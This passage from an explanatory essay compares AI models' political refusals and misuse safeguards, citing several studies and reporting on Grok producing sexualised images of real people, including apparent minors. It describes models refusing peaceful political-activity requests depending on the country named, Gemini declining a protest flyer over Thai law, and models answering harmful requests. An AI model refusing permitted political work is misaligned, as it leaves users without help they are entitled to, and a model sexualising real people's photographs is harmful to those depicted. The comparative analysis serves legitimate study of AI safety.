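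A small group of models can easily show a convincing but false pattern. Gemini, Grok, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 rank in that order both on Anthropic's even-handedness scores, from 97% to 89%, and on the share of harmful requests they answered in Deniz and colleagues' test, from 44.5% to 3.1%, so the politically fairer models appear less safe. But four models can be ranked in 24 different orders, so two unrelated rankings would match about once in 24 tries. The two tests also used different versions of Gemini. If Meta's Llama is included despite the same kind of version mismatch, the pattern disappears, because Llama was the least even-handed and also answered the largest share of harmful requests, 48.3%.

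Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, despite a more careful design. They compared four Chinese and four American models on 58 political requests and 58 equally harmful non-political ones. The gap between the Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18.4 points larger on the political requests. But 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four would have produced an increase at least that large. The increase disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

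In their more convincing experiment, which did not depend on comparing companies, they wrote requests for help with peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the cities were Beijing and Shanghai than when they were Washington and Atlanta. General caution cannot explain this, since the requested activity was identical. The Oversight Board found something similar with an American company's model, Gemini 3 Pro, which would not write a protest flyer against the King of Thailand. It cited that country's laws against insulting royalty, although the testers were asking from Australia.

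Political refusals can therefore be very narrow, which is further reason to think that a company can remove them without removing others. Seven models scored on six different tests cannot establish how strong the correlation between political frankness and weak safeguards is, or even that it exists. But GPT-5 and Claude each come close to combining frankness with strong safeguards, which suggests that frankness does not require weak ones.

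Two independent tests found Grok 4 weaker on misuse than some of OpenAI's models. In Deniz and colleagues' test, it did far worse than GPT-5 but about as well as the older GPT-4o. *SafetyFlow* (2025) reports harmful answers from Grok 4 in 25.3% of cases, against 16.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.9% for GPT-4.1. In the category concerning children, the figures were 39.2%, 22.8% and 15.7%. In xAI's own model card, Grok 4's answer rate was below 0.5%. Part of the gap between xAI's figure and the independent results may come from the system prompt, which contained Grok 4's refusal policy. Testers who used the model without that prompt would have seen a much less guarded version.

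### Failures at companies without the slogan

Anti-woke branding can't be the whole cause of weak safeguards, because Google doesn't use it and its models also have serious failures. Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request to argue for extreme acts, and Gemini 3 answered more of Deniz and colleagues' harmful requests than Grok 4 did.

Sexual images are harder to compare. In the January 2026 CNN report *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, Gold mentions that researchers had also found AI-generated videos of apparent minors in sexualised clothing or positions on TikTok and on Sora, OpenAI's video app, so the problem was not unique to xAI. These videos may have shown invented children, whereas Grok was altering photographs that real people had posted, but sexualised images of children are harmful in either case.

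Gold gives no count for Sora or TikTok, so their scale can't be compared with the millions of images that Grok posted. The companies' public responses were broadly similar. OpenAI said it "strictly prohibits" using its models to exploit children, and TikTok and X both used the phrase "zero tolerance". xAI's acceptable-use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people when Grok was generating images that undressed them.

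When Reuters reporters asked for sexualised versions of their own photographs, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every time, while Grok usually complied. Google's safeguards against harmful text are generally weak, but that weakness evidently did not extend to this kind of picture, which is another sign that companies set these safeguards one at a time.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that a company can build a system that checks whether a picture contains a child and, if so, makes the model more cautious. The check slows the product down, uses more computing power and sometimes blocks harmless pictures. Every company that makes image generators faces these drawbacks, whatever its politics, and a company that is short of users has more reason to avoid them.
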